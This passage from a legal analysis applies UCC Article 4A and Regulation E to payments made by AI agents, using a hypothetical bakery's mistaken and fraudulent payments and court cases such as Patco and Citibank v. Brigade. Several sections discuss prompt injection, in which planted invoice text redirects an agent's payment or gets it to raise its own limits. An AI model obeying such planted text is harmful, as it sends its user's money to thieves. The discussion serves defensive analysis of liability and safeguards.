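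If the AI agent resembles a legal agent, the wording of the planted text matters. A human bookkeeper who reads on an invoice that the mill has changed banks might reasonably believe it, and paying the new account would then fall within the authority to pay the invoice. But no bookkeeper could reasonably think the bakery wanted them to obey a line telling any AI agent to pay someone else. The law would therefore protect users better against planted commands than against planted false facts. Some newer models already refuse most planted commands, but false facts still mislead many of them.

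Under the provider reading, the user has a further claim in case (d). Desai and Riedl explain that a legal agent must act with the care that similar legal agents normally use. A provider might have trouble meeting that standard if its model often follows planted commands and competitors' models rarely do.

Under both legal-agent readings, it is also hard to prove what the user authorised. A bank may see what an AI agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November. The user and the provider have the record of the instructions, and each has a stake in how others interpret it. If every dispute depended on actual authority, banks would have to reconstruct a private conversation between a customer and a program to tell who owed what.

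## Article 4A's security procedure rule

An order that arrives over the internet does not show who sent it, so the bank relies on a security procedure it has agreed with the customer, such as a password plus a code from a small device. Under Article 4A, an order that passes a valid procedure is a "verified" order, and it normally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. According to the official comment, reprinted with New Mexico's statute in LegalFix's *Section 55-4A-203* (2019), the rule follows the practice of the wire transfer business, where banks treated a properly tested order as the customer's own.

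### From disputed order to refund

Suppose $4,800 has left the bakery's account and the bakery says it never authorised the payment. Under sections 4A-201 to 4A-204, who bears the loss depends on the answers to a series of questions.

1. Did the bakery authorise the order, or does agency law bind the bakery to it anyway? If so, the bakery pays and the inquiry ends.
2. Had the bakery and Bank A agreed on a security procedure for checking orders? If they hadn't, Bank A bears the loss.
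3. Was the procedure commercially reasonable? Bank A also bears the loss if it was not.
4. Did Bank A accept the order in good faith, carry out its part of the procedure and obey any restrictions the bakery had placed on its orders? Bank A must prove all of this to hold the bakery to the order.
5. Can the bakery prove that the breach did not come from its own people, systems or information? If it can, the loss returns to Bank A. If it can't, the bakery pays.

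A bank that bears the loss can try to recover the money from whoever received it. But a customer may get nothing back if the transfer paid a debt the customer owed. The official comment describes a case in which a member of a joint venture ordered a transfer without authority, but the transfer paid a debt the venture owed. The court refused to make the bank restore the money because the venture had lost nothing. The result might well be the same if an AI agent paid a genuine bill without authority.

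The last question is hard for customers. *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, as published by Public.Law, requires the bakery to rule out two groups of people. The first is anyone it ever entrusted with duties concerning payment orders or the security procedure. The second is anyone who gained access to its transmitting equipment, or who got from a source the bakery controls information that helped breach the procedure. "Information" includes access devices and software. It doesn't matter whether the bakery was careless, so it bears the loss if a virus on the bookkeeper's laptop captured the password.

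The drafters expected customers to meet this burden with evidence from criminal investigations and the bank's own inquiry. They assumed these would be thorough because wire fraud usually involves very large sums. Few people will investigate a $4,800 payment that thoroughly, so the exception may help customers less than its wording suggests for the small payments that AI agents are likely to make.

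If Bank A must refund the money, section 4A-204 also entitles the bakery to interest from the day it paid. To keep that interest, the bakery has to use ordinary care to spot the unauthorised order and report it within a reasonable time. That time can't exceed 90 days after the bank notified the bakery of the payment, and the official comment in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995) explains that it may be much shorter. A customer should notice a wholly unauthorised $1 million order quickly, but may need longer to notice that someone changed the payee on a genuine one. A customer who reports late loses the interest but not the refund.

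The parties can't contract out of most of this rule. A bank may agree to bear more of the loss than the statute requires, but it can't use its standard terms to make a customer bear losses from unauthorised orders when the statute places those losses on the bank.

### Commercial reasonableness

A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026), the judge considers

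- the wishes that the customer expressed to the bank;
- the customer's circumstances, as far as the bank knew them, including the usual size, type and frequency of its orders;
- the alternative procedures that the bank offered;
- the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use.

According to the official comment, the rule aims to encourage banks to adopt reasonable safeguards, "not to make them insurers against fraud", so the procedure doesn't have to be the best available. A large city bank may have to offer the most advanced protection to a customer that moves large sums every day, while a small rural bank with occasional customers may not. But a procedure fails the test if it falls below good practice for that kind of bank.

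A different rule applies to a customer who turns down a safer procedure. Suppose Bank A offers a procedure that is reasonable for the bakery, but the bakery refuses it and picks a cheaper or more convenient one. The law deems the chosen procedure reasonable if the bakery also expressly agreed, in a record, to be bound by any order the bank accepts under that procedure, authorised or not. A bank can't use this rule if it never offered a suitable procedure.

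### Three cases

Three cases from the early years of online banking show how much turns on the details.

Patco was a small contractor in Maine that used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll. It sent these payments on Fridays from its own office, and the largest was $36,634.74. In May 2009, thieves used one employee's password and the answers to her security questions to send six payment orders totaling $588,851 over seven days. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, which left Patco short by $345,444.

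The bank's software had flagged the fraud. It scored each transaction for risk on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and Patco's payments normally scored between 10 and 214. The stolen payments for which the court gives scores were between 563 and 790. Nobody at the bank looked at the scores or called the customer. A high score only triggered the security questions, which the bank had been asking for every transaction over $1 since June 2008. That change gave any spying program on a customer's computer a chance to record the answers each time the customer made a payment.

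In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*, Chief Judge Lynch (2012) held for the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. The bank had raised the risk of fraud and had not used the means it had to catch it. It had also applied the $1 rule to all its business customers, although the statute requires attention to each customer's circumstances. Lynch stressed that no single failure was decisive and that they counted together. The court sent the case back without ordering a refund, partly to determine whether Patco had duties of its own, and suggested that the parties might be wiser to settle.

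Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, lost $440,000 in March 2010. A phishing e-mail infected an employee's computer with a virus, and a thief then used her password and imitated her computer. The bank, BancorpSouth, had offered "dual control", under which a second employee must approve each payment order with a separate password. Choice declined it twice, the second time because one person was often alone in the office, and signed a waiver. It also declined a daily limit on transfers.

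In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*, Wollman (2014), writing for the Eighth Circuit, placed the whole loss on Choice. The court found the bank's procedures reasonable because they included the option of dual control. Choice could have used it without much trouble, since a second employee could have approved an order hours after the first one entered it. Choice also argued that a reasonable procedure must include having a person check every order for oddities. The court rejected this as a general requirement and found no evidence that this bank, with about 400,000 checking customers, had to do it. The bank's staff did not have to notice that the order's memo line, "invoice:equipment", made little sense for an escrow company.

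The third customer, the metal fabricator Experi-Metal, won even though its bank, Comerica, had a reasonable security procedure and followed it. On the morning of January 22, 2009, Experi-Metal's controller typed his login details into a fake bank website. By early afternoon a thief had used them to send 93 payment orders totalling $1,901,269, many of them to Russia and Estonia. To fund the orders, the thief moved $5 million out of an account that normally held nothing, and Comerica allowed the overdraft. Another bank warned Comerica at about 11:30, and Experi-Metal confirmed the fraud by noon, but Comerica did not cut off the thief's session until 2:05. It failed to recover $561,399 of the stolen money.

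Good faith under Article 4A means honesty and "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". In *Experi-Metal, Inc. v. Comerica Bank*, decided in June 2011, nobody doubted the honesty of Comerica's staff, so the trial judge, Duggan, decided the question on fair dealing. Comerica had to prove what a bank dealing fairly would do in such an attack and that it had done so, but it offered no adequate evidence. Experi-Metal had sent only two wires in the preceding two years, and Duggan was inclined to think that a bank dealing fairly would have stopped the transfers sooner.

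*Experi-Metal* is the weakest precedent of the three, since the bank lost largely because it failed to prove its case. Three years later, Wollman's opinion in *Choice Escrow* took a narrower view of good faith. Under that view, when software applies an agreed procedure and employees have no discretion, a court examines little beyond whether the staff handled the order as the customer could reasonably expect. Wollman distinguished *Experi-Metal* by its $5 million overdraft. A business whose AI agent wrongly sends a plausible sum from an account with enough money to cover it will probably find *Choice Escrow* harder to distinguish.

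### The 2022 amendments

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code Amendments (2022)* (2022) updated these sections without changing their structure. In section 4A-202, a customer's restriction on orders no longer has to be "written". It now needs only a "record", which can be any stored information that people can retrieve in readable form.

The amended section 4A-201, in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 62A.4A-201 Security procedure* (2023), adds biometrics to the list of methods. It also clarifies that requiring orders to come from a known e-mail address, IP address or telephone number is not by itself a security procedure, and it allows a procedure to impose duties on the customer as well as the bank. Section 4A-202 therefore requires the bank to prove only that it met its own obligations under the procedure. If the bakery has agreed to approve large orders on a separate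 device and skips that step, Bank A can still rely on the rule as long as it met its own obligations.

The Oklahoma Bar Journal describes the changes as mainly clarifications. They matter more than that for AI agents, because an agent's limits usually exist only as data. Under the older text, a bank could have argued that a digital instruction was not "written". That argument may have been weak even then, since the court in *Choice Escrow* considered whether an e-mail was an instruction and did not object to its form. Under the new wording, a mandate barring payments above $1,000 should qualify as an instruction if it reaches the bank in time.

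Washington's amendments took effect on January 1, 2024. Minnesota amended its version the same year, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, and New York's changes took effect on June 3, 2026. The Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders* still has the "written agreement" wording, as did the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4A-203* in June 2026.

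### An AI agent with valid credentials

Suppose the bakery has given its AI agent the credentials it needs to log in and send payment orders, and the agent orders a $4,800 payment for a $480 invoice. Bank A checks the credentials and finds them correct. This check establishes where the order came from, but not whether the amount is right.

The bakery will normally owe the $4,800 however a court treats the software. Even if the order is not the bakery's own under the tool reading or apparent authority, it binds the bakery as a verified order if the security procedure was reasonable and Bank A followed it. The same reasoning applies to the duplicate payment in case (b) and the wrong payee in case (c). Goodwin treats this as largely settled, except where the bank had notice that the user had withdrawn the agent's permission or where the bank breached its own procedures.

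The bakery could try to use the exception for breaches that came from elsewhere. That exception depends on whether a "person" on the statutory list caused the order, and an AI agent is not a person, so the bakery might argue that nobody on the list caused the payment. This argument seems weak because the statute covers indirect causes, and an employee of the bakery presumably connected the agent to the account and gave it the invoice. The agent provider may also be a person whom the bakery entrusted with duties concerning payment orders.

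Case (d), in which planted text sends the money to a thief, is closer. The official comment discusses a genuine order that a fraudster alters on its way to the bank so that it names a different payee. The customer normally bears the loss if the bank verified the order properly, and otherwise isn't liable. With planted text, the fraudster interferes before the order exists, so Bank A's test has even less chance of detecting it.

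To escape the loss, the bakery would have to show that the thief neither gained access to its transmitting equipment nor got useful information from the bakery. Although the thief never saw a password, the thief did in effect operate the software that sends the bakery's orders, and a court could easily call that access. Even if it did not, the bakery would have to rule out an indirect cause among its own people, such as the employee who passed the invoice to the agent. A court that read the exception generously could find for the bakery, but the burden of proof favours the bank.

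The outcome is less certain if a thief steals the bakery's credentials from the agent provider's servers. The official comment assumes that such information comes from a source that either the customer or the bank controls, but perhaps neither controls the provider's servers. Under the comment, the customer also bears the loss if the thief got the information from the customer's legal agent. Who bears the loss from a large theft could therefore depend on whether the provider is a legal agent, which made little difference to the bakery's ordinary mistakes. A provider that holds credentials for thousands of businesses could face many such disputes at once.

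The outcome of these cases may depend on evidence as often as on legal argument. After the thefts at Patco, a consultant's antivirus scan deleted the malware along with the key needed to read its settings, so nobody could establish what the malware had recorded. Similarly, a business that resets its AI agent after a bad payment could destroy the best evidence of what caused the error.

### Restrictions that bind the bank

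Customers can set up a stronger protection in advance. Bank A can rely on a verified order only if it also complied with any agreement or instruction restricting which orders it may accept. In the official comment's examples, a customer forbids orders above a certain amount, orders that exceed the balance of particular accounts, or orders to any payee not on a list. If the bakery has told Bank A to accept no order above $1,000 and the bank pays one for $4,800, the bank can't use the security procedure to make the bakery pay, even if every password was correct.

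For designers of AI agents, this is probably the most important part of the rule. The same $1,000 limit in the agent's own settings doesn't bind Bank A, which may not know about it. If the agent ignores or misreads its settings, the order will still pass the bank's test. If the limit is set at the bank, the bank has to check the order against it, and the check works even when planted text has taken over the agent.

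The restriction must be in a record (or a writing, in states with the older text) and must not conflict with an existing agreement between the bank and the customer. It must also arrive early enough, and in such a form, that the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act on it.

A customer's limit on wires also has to be an instruction. Four months before its loss, Choice Escrow forwarded a warning about fraud to the bank and asked whether it could limit wires to foreign banks. The bank replied that it couldn't stop only foreign wires and recommended dual control. Choice didn't pursue the matter, and the $440,000 went to Cyprus. The court held that Choice had only made an inquiry. A mandate that describes a user's "preferred" budget might fail for a similar reason.

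Under the official comment, a customer can include a restriction in the security procedure or state it separately, and the bank must obey it either way. The distinction matters only when a court judges whether the procedure was reasonable. In *Patco*, the court did not count the bank's limit on Patco's ACH withdrawals as a security procedure, but in *Choice Escrow* the parties agreed that daily transfer limits were a security procedure.

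This protection has a gap because the duty to obey restrictions belongs to the rule on verified orders, so a bank that violates a restriction may still argue that the customer authorised the payment. The bank would gain little from arguing apparent authority, because it had the limit on file. But if the agent is merely a tool, the $4,800 order may count as the bakery's own, and the bakery would have to sue for breach of the agreement. The First Circuit let Patco's contract claim go forward as potentially consistent with Article 4A. The University at Buffalo School of Law's *Bank Liability for Fraudulent Wire Transfers* warns that Article 4A may preclude a separate contract claim in New York. The bakery would be better off with an agreement that expressly frees it from paying any order above the limit.

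The table shows how two restrictions would affect the four test cases if the bank applied them correctly.

| Case | No order above $1,000 | Only payees on a list |
|---|---|---|
| (a) $4,800 to the mill | Stopped | Paid |
| (b) $480 to the mill, twice | Paid | Paid |
| (c) $480 to a company with a similar name | Paid | Stopped, unless that company is also on the list |
| (d) $480 to a fraudster's account | Paid | Stopped |

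The list must identify payees by account number, because a fraudster can give the mill's name with a different account. Neither restriction catches the duplicate order, since each order is acceptable on its own.

There must also be a safe way to change restrictions. According to the official comment, the bank and customer are expected to agree on a procedure for this. If the AI agent's credentials are enough to raise the limit or add a payee, planted text can make the agent do that before sending the payment. Comerica's system suitably separated the power to change permissions from the power to make payments, since only Experi-Metal's president could change other users' permissions.

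### A reasonable procedure when the sender is software

No court appears to have decided what security procedure is commercially reasonable for a customer whose orders usually come from an AI agent. Courts have largely settled on multifactor authentication for orders from people, according to Baird Holm's *Bank Frauds and Fallout* (2026). This requires at least two different kinds of proof, which can be something the user knows (such as a password), has (such as a device that generates codes) or is (such as a fingerprint). A Connecticut court held in 2021 that most commercial customers need this protection.

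Multifactor authentication works because a thief who learns a password still lacks the device. An AI agent has no fingerprint, and if it can read both the password and the codes, anyone who controls the agent can supply both. The bank's system would record two factors, though they would give the protection of only one. *Patco* involved a similar weakness, because a single spying program could capture the password and the security answers together. A court that followed Lynch's reasoning could find such a procedure unreasonable, at least if the bank knew that software was sending the orders and had better methods available.

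Dual control has a similar problem. Wollman valued it because two employees are unlikely to fall for the same scam, but the tests of false product claims suggest that two AI agents built on the same model may well fall for the same text. A second agent's approval therefore adds much less protection than a second person's, unless the agents use different models and see different information.

Automated agents also make it harder to spot unusual activity. Ninety-three orders in a morning were a clear sign of fraud at a company that rarely sent wires, but they could be a normal batch for an agent that pays suppliers. An agent that runs on its provider's servers may also share an internet address with many other customers' agents. But the bank can learn what is normal for a particular agent, as the software in *Patco* did for that company's payroll. How much monitoring a court would require depends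 partly on what similar banks do. The frauds in all three cases date from 2009 and 2010, when monitoring was less common, so the same level may not be enough now.

A bank is judged on the circumstances it knew about, so a business that gives an AI agent an employee's login without telling the bank can't easily complain that the security procedure was designed for people. If the business does tell the bank, the bank has to consider whether the procedure still suits the customer. The bank could, for example, issue the agent its own credentials so that it can restrict the agent's orders more tightly than the owner's.

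The bank may then offer a procedure in which a person approves unusual payments. Many businesses will be tempted to refuse because they use an AI agent to avoid approving payments. They could argue that the procedure is unsuitable for a customer that wants automation, much as Choice argued that dual control did not suit a small office. Choice's argument failed because it could have used dual control with little disruption. A business would have a better case against approving every $20 order than against approving a few large ones each week. A business that turns down a reasonable procedure and signs the waiver will probably bear the loss if a fraudster takes over its agent.

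## Article 4A's rules for mistaken orders and for getting money back

A wrong order sent with valid credentials usually binds the user, so the user normally has to recover the money from whoever received it. Article 4A makes some exceptions, and the most useful one for users of AI agents applies when the bank had agreed to check orders for mistakes.

### Errors that the bank agreed to catch

Section 4A-205 covers an order that names the wrong beneficiary, an order for more than the sender intended, and an accidental duplicate. The bakery's $4,800 payment, its double payment and its payment to a company with a similar name all seem to qualify. Under Pennsylvania's version, published by Counsel Stack, the loss moves from the bakery to Bank A only if all of these conditions hold:

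1. The bakery and Bank A had agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors, and the bakery sent the order under that procedure. A procedure that checks only who sent the order is not enough.
2. The order contained one of the three errors.
3. The bakery, or whoever transmitted the order for it, followed the procedure.
4. Bank A did not follow the procedure, and would have detected the error if it had.

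The bakery has to prove that it complied and that Bank A would have caught the error if it had complied too. If the bakery proves both, it owes nothing for a duplicate or a payment to the wrong beneficiary. For an excessive payment, it owes only the amount it meant to send. Bank A then has to recover the rest from the recipient.

The official comment, reprinted by the South Carolina Senate, describes a procedure for each error. A bank can require special verification before it pays an account the customer does not normally pay. It can assign different codes to different amounts, so that a $1,000,000 order with the code for a smaller sum stands out. It can also require a unique number on each order and keep a record of the numbers it has received. The comment justifies the rule on a "last-clear-chance" theory. The customer may have been careless, but the bank had the last opportunity to prevent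 the loss and had agreed to use it.

These procedures mostly catch differences between what the sender decided and what it sent, but an AI agent often makes its mistake earlier, when deciding what to send. An agent that reads $480 as $4,800 will attach the code for $4,800. An agent that writes a new order after a dropped connection may give it a new number. If Bank A asks about an unfamiliar account, the agent that chose the account may confirm it. Bank A has followed the procedure in each case, so the bakery bears the loss.

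A better procedure would compare each order with information the agent did not produce. For example, the bakery's accounting software could send Bank A a list of unpaid invoices, with the amount and the payee's account number for each. The bank would reject any order that matched no invoice on the list, or that matched one it had already paid. This would catch all three errors if the list was right and the agent could not edit it. The order would still be unconditional, as Article 4A requires, because the check would be part of a separate agreement.

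Section 4A-205 can also close the gap in limits set at the bank. If the bakery and Bank A had agreed to use a $1,000 limit to detect errors and the bank ignored it, the bakery would owe $480 even if it had authorised the $4,800 order, because section 4A-205 covers authorised orders. The section requires an agreement, so an instruction that the bakery sends on its own does not count. The parties can vary this section by contract, so Bank A could offer to check for errors and disclaim liability for failing to do so.

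A customer who benefits from section 4A-205 must also report the error promptly, within the same time limit as for unauthorised orders. A late report costs the customer more than interest, because the customer is liable for any loss the bank proves the delay caused, up to the amount of the order. The bakery would owe nothing for the delay if the money was already beyond recovery. Section 4A-505, as reprinted by the South Carolina Senate, separately bars a customer from contesting a debit if they do not object within one year of being notified of it.

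### Orders that pass through a third party

Some orders reach the bank through a separate communication system, which may garble them. Section 4A-206 treats that system as the sender's legal agent for transmitting the order, so the sender is responsible for the garbled version. In the official comment's example, a bank instructs a private clearing house to arrange a payment of $100,000, but a malfunction changes the amount to $1,000,000. Under the section, the bank has issued an order for $1,000,000. Whether the clearing house must compensate the bank depends on their contract, the system's rules and other law. The section does not apply to systems run by the Federal Reserve Banks, so if a Reserve Bank garbles an order, the error counts as its own.

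Section 4A-206 fits an agent provider best when the user has set the terms of the payment. Suppose the bakery types "pay the mill $480 from our account at Bank A" into a provider's app, and the provider's server sends the bank an order for $4,800. The provider has received one set of terms and passed on another, much like the clearing house. The comparison is weaker if the bakery uploads an invoice and asks the AI agent to deal with it, because the section assumes that the sender has given the system a payment order addressed to a bank, and in this case the provider's software writes the order. A program that runs entirely on the bakery's computer involves no third-party system.

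The classification will rarely decide whether the bakery or Bank A bears the loss. According to the comment, section 4A-206 applies a broader principle of agency law, under which an order binds the sender if the sender's legal agent transmitted it. Even if that principle did not cover the provider, the security procedure rule would usually bind the bakery.

The section could still matter when the bakery tries to hold Bank A responsible for an error, because anyone who transmits an order for the sender must also follow the error-detecting procedure. If the provider's server drops the unique number from each order, the bakery can't blame Bank A for missing a duplicate. It would have to claim against the provider, whose terms of service may well limit what the bakery can recover.

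### Payment by account number

A payment order usually gives the beneficiary's name and account number, but the software that processes it may use only the number. Section 4A-207 lets the beneficiary's bank pay the numbered account even if the name belongs to someone else, unless the bank knows about the mismatch. According to the official comment, requiring banks to check names against account numbers would lose the benefits of automated payment.

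The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule in *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (Niemeyer, 2025). Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years. In October 2018, someone who had hacked into Studco's e-mail system sent the company a message that appeared to come from Olympic and gave new bank details. The sender's address ended in .net rather than Olympic's .com, and the new account was at a local credit union in Virginia, although Olympic was based in Ohio.

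Studco sent four ACH payments totalling $558,868.71 to the new account without verifying the change. The scammers had recruited the account's owner, Lesa Taylor, through a job advertisement, and she apparently thought the payments were legitimate. Nobody recovered any of the money, and Studco had to pay Olympic again.

The credit union's software generated a warning for each deposit because Taylor's name did not match Olympic's. But it generated hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, including for differences as small as a missing initial, and nobody read them. The trial judge held the credit union liable because reasonable routines would have revealed the problem. The Fourth Circuit reversed because a bank may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number don't match, and there was no evidence that any individual at the credit union knew.

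Judge Wynn, who agreed with the result, was less sure about the evidence. An employee had begun investigating Taylor's account in late October, before the last two deposits, and might have seen the earlier warnings. Wynn would instead have ruled for the credit union on the ground that a sender can seek a refund only from its own bank. Studco would have had to claim against JPMorgan Chase, and Chase could then have claimed against the credit union.

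The court's reasoning may produce odd results as banks automate more of this work. If only an individual's knowledge counts, a bank whose AI agent reads every warning might legally know no more than a bank that ignores them all. A court might hesitate to find that the bank lacked knowledge if the AI agent had investigated a mismatch and concluded that it was probably fraud.

Section 4A-207 also gives the sender some protection. Suppose the bakery's AI agent enters the mill's name with another company's account number, and Bank B pays the other company. The bakery doesn't have to pay for the order if it proves that the other company wasn't entitled to the money. It loses this protection if Bank A proves that the bakery had notice that banks may pay by number alone. Bank A can prove this with a statement the bakery signed, and one statement covers every later order, so a form the owner signed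 years ago could defeat the protection for orders that an AI agent sends today.

### Cancellation, refunds and damages

Under section 4A-211, the bakery can cancel an order without Bank A's consent if its message arrives in time for Bank A to act before executing the order. After Bank A executes the order, the bakery needs its consent, unless the payment system's rules allow cancellation without it. Bank A must also cancel its own order to Bank B for the bakery's cancellation to take effect.

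Once Bank B has accepted the order, it can agree to cancel only if the payment was unauthorised or if a sender mistakenly issued a duplicate, paid someone who was not entitled to the money, or paid more than the beneficiary was entitled to. All three of the bakery's mistakes fit this list. But Bank B has little reason to agree, since it would then have to get the money back from its own customer. A sender who asks for a late cancellation may have to cover the bank's resulting losses and expenses, including lawyers' fees.

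Whether a mistaken order can be cancelled also depends on timing. Under a rule reprinted by the South Carolina Senate, a bank may treat an order or a cancellation that arrives after its daily cut-off as if it had arrived the next business day. A mistake made late at night on a slow payment system may therefore still be reversible in the morning, but a payment over FedNow or RTP will usually be complete before anyone notices the mistake.

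Section 4A-402 lets a sender get its money back if the transfer is never completed. Each sender claims a refund from the bank it paid, so the money goes back one bank at a time. According to the official comment, this rule covers an order to pay an account that does not exist. An AI agent that invents an account number may therefore do less harm than one that picks a stranger's real account. A transfer that reaches the beneficiary named in the order is complete, and the sender gets no refund under this section even if the payment was a mistake.

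If an order requires the transfer to go through a particular intermediary bank and that bank fails while holding the money, the loss generally falls on whoever chose that bank. An AI agent that specifies the route could expose its user to this risk.

If the bank makes the mistake, section 4A-305 limits what the customer can recover. Suppose Bank A fails to carry out the bakery's $480 order, the mill withholds the flour, and the bakery loses the $5,000 it would have earned from a wedding. Bank A may owe interest and certain expenses, but it does not owe the $5,000, a consequential loss, unless it expressly agreed to cover such losses. This limit does not protect agent providers, so if the provider's software caused the missed payment, the bakery could try to claim the $5,000 from the provider, subject to their contract.

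### Citibank's accidental repayment of Revlon's loan

When a mistaken transfer is complete and binds the sender, Article 4A leaves the sender's claim against the recipient to the law of restitution, which deals with benefits that someone should not be allowed to keep. A payment Citibank made in August 2020, described in the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), shows how this law works and how uncertain the outcome can be.

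Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, collecting its payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11, Revlon wanted to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software was to record the whole loan as repaid, while sending the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. The software sent every payment out by default. To keep the principal in the bank, staff had to enter the wash account's number in three fields, but they entered it in only one.

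Citibank required one person to enter the transaction, another to check it and a senior manager to give final approval. All three wrongly believed that one field was enough. The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without stating the amount. The employee who saw it expected the interest to go out, so he clicked "yes". Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money in addition to the interest.

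The loan was not due for another three years. Revlon appeared to be insolvent, and its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the lenders had received far more than they could have got by selling the debt. Citibank found the error the next morning during a routine check and began asking for the money back that afternoon. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers refused to return about $500 million. Citibank started suing them on August 17, and the trial court quickly barred them from disposing of the money while the case continued.

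Someone who pays money by mistake can normally recover it, even if the mistake was careless. A recipient has a defence if it relied on the payment and changed its position so much that having to return the money would be unjust. The managers raised another defence, discharge for value, which applies when a third party pays off a debt by mistake. The creditor can keep the money if it had no notice of the mistake and did not cause it by a misrepresentation.

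New York's highest court had adopted this defence in 1991, in *Banque Worms*. A bank mishandled a client's change of instructions and paid nearly $2 million to the client's lender. The loan was due, the lender had demanded repayment, and nothing suggested to the lender that the payment was a mistake. The court let the lender keep the money, partly because Article 4A favours the finality of wire transfers.

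In 2021, Jesse Furman, the trial judge in the Revlon case, ruled for the managers. Each lender had received exactly what it was owed. Furman thought they could reasonably believe that Revlon had repaid the loan, since it seemed very unlikely that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had sent nearly $1 billion by accident.

The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022 and gave two reasons. One was that the managers had notice of the mistake. The court asked whether a prudent person who stood to lose money by being wrong would have made inquiries. There were several warning signs:

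- Citibank had not announced an early repayment, as the loan agreement required.
- Revlon seemed unable to raise that much money.
- It could have bought back some of the debt much more cheaply.
- Four days earlier, it had made an offer to other creditors in order to avoid having to repay this loan early.

A phone call to Citibank would have revealed the error. It made no difference that the managers may honestly have believed the payment was real.

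The other reason was that, in New York, discharge for value protects only a creditor whose debt is already due. Cases from other states had not mentioned this requirement, so the result could differ elsewhere. Judge Leval, who wrote the opinion, added that he personally doubted whether the defence covers a payment nobody intended to make. Citibank understood what it owed but made the payment by mistake because it misunderstood which boxes to fill in.

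Discharge for value will rarely matter when an AI agent pays from its user's own account, because the defence concerns payments by third parties. It could matter if an agent provider pays users' bills from its own funds and collects from them later. Suppose a user cancels an instruction to pay a bill that is due, but the provider's software pays it anyway. The provider would be in much the same position as the bank in *Banque Worms*, and the creditor could probably keep the money.

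### The bakery's three mistakes

Suppose now that each of the bakery's mistaken payments has gone through and that the names and account numbers match. The table shows what the bakery owes Bank A for the payments it sent and what someone has to recover from the recipient.

| Case | No procedure for detecting errors | Bank A skipped an agreed check that would have caught the error | To recover |
|---|---|---|---|
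| (a) $4,800 instead of $480 | $4,800 | $480 | $4,320 from the mill |
| (b) $480 twice | $960 | $480 | $480 from the mill |
| (c) Payee with a similar name | $480 | Nothing | $480 from the other company |

Without an agreed procedure, the bakery has to pursue the recipient and bears the loss if it can't recover the money. If Bank A skipped a check that would have caught the error, the bank has to pursue the recipient and bears that loss instead. If Bank A carried out the check properly and still missed the error, the result is the same as in the first column.

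The claim against the mill should be strong in cases (a) and (b). The mill was owed $480, and its own records should show that it received too much. It will probably also want to keep the bakery as a customer. The main complication arises if the bakery owes the mill on other invoices already due. The mill could then reasonably apply the excess to those invoices, and the bakery would have paid sooner than it planned, but only money it owed.

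Case (c) is worse for the bakery. The mill has not been paid, so the bakery has to find another $480 for it. The other company has no right to the first payment unless the bakery owes it money too, but it has no business relationship to protect and may not answer a request to return the payment. It could also be insolvent. Citibank could afford to sue within a week over $500 million, but a lawsuit over $480 could easily cost more than it recovers. The bakery or Bank A, whichever has to pursue the other company, may therefore decide to accept the loss.

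## Regulation E's cap on consumer losses and its exclusion for shared credentials

A homeowner who pays a plumber from a personal account has more protection than the bakery. Under Article 4A, an order that passes a reasonable security procedure usually binds the customer even if a thief sent it. Under Regulation E, a consumer who promptly reports a thief's transfers loses at most $50, even if the thief had the right password. But the consumer can lose this protection by giving the password to someone else, as many users of AI agents do.

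### What counts as unauthorised

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer from a consumer's account is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

- a person other than the consumer initiated it;
- that person had no actual authority to do so;
- the consumer received no benefit from it.

The definition excludes some transfers that meet these conditions. One exclusion covers fraud by the consumer or an accomplice. Another covers transfers by the bank or its employees, though the consumer doesn't bear losses from their mistakes or fraud anyway. The furnishing exclusion matters most for AI agents. It covers transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an access device, which is a means of access, such as a debit card or PIN, that the consumer can use to start a transfer.

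"Person" means a human being or an organisation, so it does not include software.

The condition about benefit can also be hard to apply when the consumer benefits from only part of a transfer. If someone without authority pays the homeowner's genuine electricity bill, the homeowner has benefited and the payment is not unauthorised. If $4,800 goes to a plumber who was owed $480, the homeowner has benefited from a tenth of the transfer, and the regulation does not explain how to treat the rest. A court would probably treat only the excess as unauthorised, but a bank could argue that the definition applies to each transfer as a whole.

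### How much the consumer can lose

The consumer's share of an unauthorised transfer depends almost entirely on how quickly the consumer reports it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets three levels:

- A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that an access device is lost or stolen owes at most $50.
- A consumer who takes longer owes at most $500. This consists of up to $50 for transfers during the two business days, plus any later transfers that the bank shows a timely report would have prevented.
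- A consumer who fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it faces no cap on transfers made after the 60 days and before the report. Here too, the bank must show that a timely report would have prevented them.

Suppose a thief steals the homeowner's debit card on Monday, March 2, 2026, and the homeowner notices the same day. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday, $600 on Thursday and another $900 on June 3. The bank sends a statement showing the first two transfers on March 31, so the 60 days end on May 30. If the bank can show that earlier reports would have stopped the later transfers, the homeowner owes the following:

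| Homeowner reports on | Homeowner owes | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, March 4 | $50 | $50 of Tuesday's $100 |
| Friday, March 6 | $500 | $50 of Tuesday's $100 and $450 of Thursday's $600 |
| Friday, June 5 | $1,400 | The same $500 and all of the $900 |

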